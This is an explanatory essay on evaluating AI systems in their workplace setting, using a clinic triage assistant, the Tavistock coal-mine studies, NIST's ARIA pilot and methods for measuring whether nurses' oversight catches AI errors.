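A user trial often tests one person with one system for less than an hour, but in a clinic the same system is part of work shared by several people. A triage assistant, for example, might read a patient's message and suggest how urgent the case is. A receptionist decides which patients to send to it, a nurse approves its suggestion, a doctor sees the patient, and a manager sets how many cases the nurse must handle. Differences in these arrangements can make the same model succeed in one clinic and fail in another, so evaluators have to test the arrangements along with the model.

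### Coal mines and the socio-technical idea

Researchers at the Tavistock Institute developed the idea of a socio-technical system while studying British coal mines around 1950. Mines were adopting mechanised longwall mining, in which a large team works along one long wall of coal. Psych Safety's *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, a summary of Trist and Bamforth's 1951 paper, describes how the change broke up the small, self-organising groups that safety and output had depended on. Trist and Bamforth concluded that organisations should design their technology and social arrangements together.

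A later Tavistock study by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, *Alternative Work Organizations*, compared two coal faces in the same seam that used the same cutting technology but organised the work differently. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. On the "composite" face, 41 men shared responsibility for every task, rotated jobs and shifts under a system they had devised, and split one pay packet equally.

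| | Conventional | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Working time spent on extra tasks and delays | 32% | under 1% |
| Absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Weeks before the team first missed a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Output, as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

The last row allows for differences in the seam and in how well each pit carried coal away.

Most of the extra work on the conventional face was work that one group had made for another. The men who cut the coal were paid by the yard, so they didn't mind leaving some coal for the next group to dig out, and that group didn't object because it was paid for the digging. Managers regarded the face as a normal, regular producer and at first did not believe that how they had organised the team was the problem.

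Trist and colleagues compared only one coalface of each kind, which they considered enough to establish the direction of the difference but not its size. The composite team had also chosen its own members, who may have been more motivated or better at working together.

If a clinic's receptionist has a target for calls per hour, an AI assistant that writes quick, vague summaries will help meet it but leave the nurse to ring patients back. An evaluator who times only the receptionist will report a saving. Staff time per patient, from first message to appointment, is a better measure because it includes the nurse's extra work.

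### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, sort evaluations into three layers. *Capability* tests examine the AI system and its components, *human interaction* tests examine what happens when people use it, and *systemic impact* tests examine its effects on the wider structures around it. For misinformation, the three layers would measure how often the system makes false statements, whether people believe them, and whether public trust in shared sources of information declines.

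The table applies the layers to the triage assistant.

| Layer | What the clinic could measure |
|---|---|
| Capability | Share of written cases given the right urgency; accuracy in each language that patients use; symptoms invented in summaries |
| Human interaction | Share of patients who mention the deciding symptom; share of wrong suggestions the nurse corrects; right suggestions the nurse rejects |
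| Systemic impact | Missed emergencies across the whole clinic; waiting times; work passed to other staff; whether patients who can't type easily wait longer |

An assistant can pass at the first two layers and still do harm at the third. Suppose a clinic has 25 same-day appointments, and its nurses used to mark about 20 patients a day as urgent. A cautious assistant raises that to 35, and the nurses agree that each of those patients could be urgent. Ten of them now get no same-day appointment, and they may include someone whose need was greater than that of the patients who got in. Testing the assistant on individual cases can't reveal this harm, because it depends on how many appointments the clinic has.

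Weidinger and colleagues note that the boundaries between layers are gradual and that evaluators can work on all three at once. In their 2023 survey, 85.6% of existing safety evaluations tested the first layer, capability, while 9.1% tested human interaction and 5.3% tested systemic impact (Google DeepMind, 2023). These proportions may have changed since then.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

The US standards institute NIST combined tests with and without people in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The applications had to discuss a TV series without spoilers, plan meals around someone's diet, or plan a trip. These harmless tasks stood in for riskier ones. For example, keeping a plot twist secret represented protecting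 personal or dangerous information.

NIST (2025) used three levels of testing:

- *Model testing* used a fixed list of prompts. The meal planner got eight, about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July.
- *Red teaming* had people try to make the application break its rules, for instance by suggesting an ingredient that the user is allergic to.
- *Field testing* had people use the application for a realistic purpose, then answer questions such as whether they trusted it and how likely they were to cook the meal.

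*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the online red-teaming exercise, which was open to any adult living in the US. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) bases the published scores on questionnaires from only 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, combined with experts' annotations of 196 sessions. It converts all of these to a scale from 0 to 10, on which higher scores mean more risk that the application is invalid or unreliable.

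| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Greenberg and colleagues warn against ranking the applications, because each did a different task and the scores don't account for uncertainty. Comparing scores across each row is more useful. Fixed prompts made the travel planner and TV guide look better than they did with people, and made the meal planner look much worse.

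Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the meal planner's result: users missed problems that experts spotted, the model handled the scripted prompts badly, or the prompts didn't resemble real use. The detailed scores count against the first explanation. Experts annotated five of the same items in both kinds of test, and their scores averaged 6.30 in model testing and 2.84 in field testing, so they too found fewer problems when people used the application normally. With so few sessions, some of the gap could still be due to chance.

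The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores. This rule is cautious, but it means the result can depend on the weakest evidence. The meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from a small sample of scripted conversations, and averaging the three levels would have given it 4.2.

Experts also struggled to agree on what counts as a failure. In one set of 741 judgements, they couldn't tell in 111 whether an application had broken its rules.

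*Reality Check* (2025) argues that field testing can capture how people adapt as they use AI in a particular setting. It also argues that the test is less likely to have appeared in a model's training data, because nobody can anticipate what thousands of testers will type. But ARIA's field testers weren't at work with colleagues, patients or targets, and they rated each application after using it briefly. The pilot therefore covered only Weidinger's first two layers. In its 2024 plans, NIST proposed a separate challenge to improve measures of societal impact.

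### From real uses to comparable scenarios

Two evaluations of the same assistant can reach different results because they test different situations. Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, propose a standard way to describe those situations. An expert in the field first fills in a worksheet with six entries. For the triage assistant, it might look like this:

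| Entry | Triage assistant |
|---|---|
| Use case | Suggest how soon the clinic should see a patient |
| Sector | Healthcare, general practice |
| Users | Direct: receptionists and nurses. Indirect: patients and doctors |
| Intended outcomes | Urgent patients get an appointment the same day |
| Expected impacts | Positive: shorter waits. Negative: missed emergencies, more calls back |
| Measures | Missed emergencies per 1,000 patients; staff minutes per patient |

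Choong and colleagues used the worksheet with 17 experts from the US financial industry, who supplied six use cases, including drafting credit memos and reporting suspicious transactions. Claude Sonnet 4 then expanded these into 107 scenarios. It first wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions, then lists of users, benefits, risks and measures, and finally a story for each scenario with an objective for the testers. Two researchers checked the scenarios by hand, and the team reviewed the output of each step before starting the next, to avoid developing unrealistic titles into full scenarios.

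The entry for indirect users is probably the most valuable part, since it requires the evaluator to name people who never use the system but are harmed by its mistakes. But Choong and colleagues have not yet run AI systems on the scenarios or formally tested their checklist for judging whether a scenario is ready to use. The experts came from some of the largest US banks and an industry non-profit, and every use they described was internal. They also stressed that they "can't get it wrong" with customers, so the scenarios leave out the customer-facing uses that worry them most.

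### What socio-technical guidelines add

Herrmann compares guidelines for human-centred AI, most of which describe what the system should be like, with socio-technical guidelines, which describe the work around it. The socio-technical guidelines are eight rules of thumb that Herrmann and colleagues had drawn from 17 papers and checked against 306 problems in 13 cases, in areas such as healthcare and manufacturing. Only one of those cases involved AI, so Herrmann revised the rules using 18 papers on human-centred AI.

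Guidelines for human-centred AI and Herrmann's rules differ most clearly over control. Under the guidelines, a person should be able to intervene, for instance with a stop button. Herrmann's rules also cover whether staff can choose when to use the AI, divide tasks differently among themselves, or take over part of a process without shutting the rest down. In the clinic, nurses might handle all messages about babies themselves and leave the assistant on for everyone else. An evaluator can check whether the nurses have the authority to do this and whether they ever use it.

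The socio-technical rules also include a test of whether the effort of using a system is in balance with the benefit people get from it, and the conventional coal face failed that test badly. The AI guidelines include more on fairness to people who don't use the system but are affected by its output.

Herrmann points out that trust spreads through relationships, so a nurse may trust the assistant because a respected colleague does. If 20 nurses in one clinic all follow the same colleague's opinion, their questionnaire ratings are closer to one independent opinion than to 20, and an evaluator would learn more by surveying four nurses in each of five clinics.

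### Testing whether oversight works

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, but a nurse who approves every suggestion from such a system isn't necessarily catching its mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using it, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and get public approval.

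More recent evidence suggests that people can sometimes oversee an AI effectively. Clinicians who could overrule an AI were more accurate than it was in three of the seven data sets that Campagner and colleagues analysed, but not in the other four. These mixed results support Green's demand for evidence more than the claim that oversight can't work. They also come from clinicians judging individual cases, whereas a clinic needs to know how well its own nurses perform at the end of a long shift.

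The easiest evidence to collect is the record of *overrides*, cases where a nurse rejected the assistant's suggestion. The override rate means little by itself, because a nurse who overrides 3% of suggestions may be approving almost everything unread, or may be correcting every error of a system that is right 97% of the time.

To estimate what share of an AI system's errors its nurses catch, a clinic has to check both the suggestions they override and a sample of those they approve. Suppose nurses override 30 of 1,000 suggestions. Doctors review these and find that 12 overrides corrected an error, while 18 replaced a right suggestion with a wrong one. The doctors also review 200 of the 970 approvals and find 4 errors, which suggests that the nurses missed about 19 in total. On this estimate, the nurses caught 12 of about 31 errors, or 39%. But an estimate based on 4 errors in 200 approvals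 is rough, and the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

Planted errors give a more precise answer. The clinic adds old cases with known outcomes to the nurse's queue, so no current patient is at risk. Some of these cases come with a wrong suggestion and some with a right one, because if all the suggestions were wrong, a nurse who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The wrong suggestions should resemble the assistant's real mistakes, since an absurd one is easy to catch.

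The clinic can test the effect of workload at the same time by giving more cases to randomly chosen shifts. If nurses catch 45 of 60 planted errors on normal shifts and 27 of 60 on busy ones, the drop is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13 to 47. An interval that accounted for the same few nurses making all the decisions would be somewhat wider. A result like this would give the manager a reason to limit the number of cases per shift, which might help more than changing the model.

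Planting errors can also change the behaviour being measured. If the assistant is wrong on 3 cases in 100 and the clinic plants 10 more errors, nurses will meet four times as many errors as usual and may become more watchful. Planting only one error per 100 cases avoids most of this effect, but the clinic would then need 12,000 cases to collect the 120 planted errors in the example. A small clinic would have to share the test with other clinics or accept a less precise result.

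Spotting an error helps only if the nurse can act on it. Evaluators should measure how long it takes to override the assistant, count how many overrides managers reverse, and ask whether nurses who override it often are criticised for slowing the queue. Receptionists and patients notice mistakes too. An actor playing a patient could say that the assistant has misunderstood a symptom, and evaluators could record whether anyone reviews the case.

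### Effects that take months to appear

Trist and colleagues also followed two neighbouring composite coal faces for 20 months. Both teams shared their pay equally, but the men on the first face mostly kept to one task and one place, while those on the second rotated. For about 15 months the first team extracted over 93% of the available coal and the second over 95%.

Conditions then got worse as the coal became thinner, the stone in it became thicker, and managers ordered deeper cuts. Extraction fell to 87% on the first face and 90% on the second, so the gap barely changed. But absence rose on the first face and stayed level on the second. A study that ended after a year, or that measured only output, would have missed how much better the rotating team coped with the strain.

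A clinic should similarly keep measuring after the first few months, and should measure more than speed and accuracy. One reason is loss of skill, which may explain why the endoscopists in a study that Margondai and colleagues discuss found fewer precancerous growths without AI once AI had become routine. The clinic could test its own nurses by having them sort old cases without the assistant every six months. If they got 80% right at first and 74% right later, the 95% confidence interval for the decline would be about −2 to 14 percentage points with 200 cases each time, and about 2 to 10 with 1,000.

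A comparison over time can't separate the assistant's effect from other changes, such as new staff. A health service with several clinics can reduce this problem by introducing the assistant on different dates, in random order, and comparing the clinics that have it with those still waiting. Repeating the trust questionnaire and the planted errors at each check would show whether nurses' trust is rising while they catch fewer mistakes.

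Workarounds are harder to measure because they can hide a system's faults. On the conventional coal face, the men who shovelled coal left an average of 11% of it behind, and managers paid the next shift to clear it. This kept production going, and the managers came to see it as normal. In a clinic, a receptionist who notices that the assistant underrates back pain might start adding the word "severe" to patients' messages. Waiting times would look fine until that receptionist was away. Evaluators can look for workarounds by comparing what patients said with what staff typed, and by spending a day at the front desk.

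Organisations never find out about some outcomes. Choong and colleagues found that banks struggle to link their reports of suspicious transactions to what law enforcement does with them, so it is hard to tell whether better reports help. Likewise, a clinic may not hear that a patient it sent home went to a hospital elsewhere the next day. The clinic could contact a random sample of patients after 30 days, including some whom the assistant marked as not urgent.

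### Do findings from one workplace apply to another?

Fitting a study more closely to one clinic may make it less informative about others. Trist and colleagues expected the better conventional coal faces to outproduce the worse composite ones, and clinics will vary too. Suppose eight clinics test the triage assistant, and the share of patients given the right urgency rises by an average of 5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5 points between clinics. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 1 to 9 points, so the assistant helps on average. But a ninth clinic's result would probably fall between about −8 and 18 points, so that clinic could easily do worse with the assistant.

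The usual reply is that evaluators can standardise the scenarios and measures and let the results differ. NIST has moved in this direction. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, ARIA manager Mark Przybocki said NIST recognises the need for both general and context-specific approaches. In August 2026, NIST asked for comments on a four-stage method for designing tests around a particular system's risks and goals (UMBC, 2026). In September, it published a manual on planning ARIA-style evaluations. Kennedy and colleagues describe an exercise in which Singapore and partner institutes tested language models for bias across nine countries and languages, using a method designed to work elsewhere.

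This reply is right about measures. If every clinic counts missed emergencies per 1,000 patients the same way, a health service can see which clinics do badly with the assistant and look for the cause in their staffing or routines. The reply is less convincing about scenarios, because a standard scenario has to leave out local details, such as the number of same-day appointments, that may decide whether the assistant helps. Choong and colleagues call it an open question how similar two scenarios must be for a fair comparison.

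A health service could use the same core of perhaps 40 scenarios in every clinic and let each clinic add 10 more. The core would show how clinics differ, and the additions would cover local risks, such as a long drive to the nearest hospital. A ninth clinic could then start from what the other eight learned. It would still need to test its own nurses by planting errors in their queue before relying on them to catch the assistant's mistakes.
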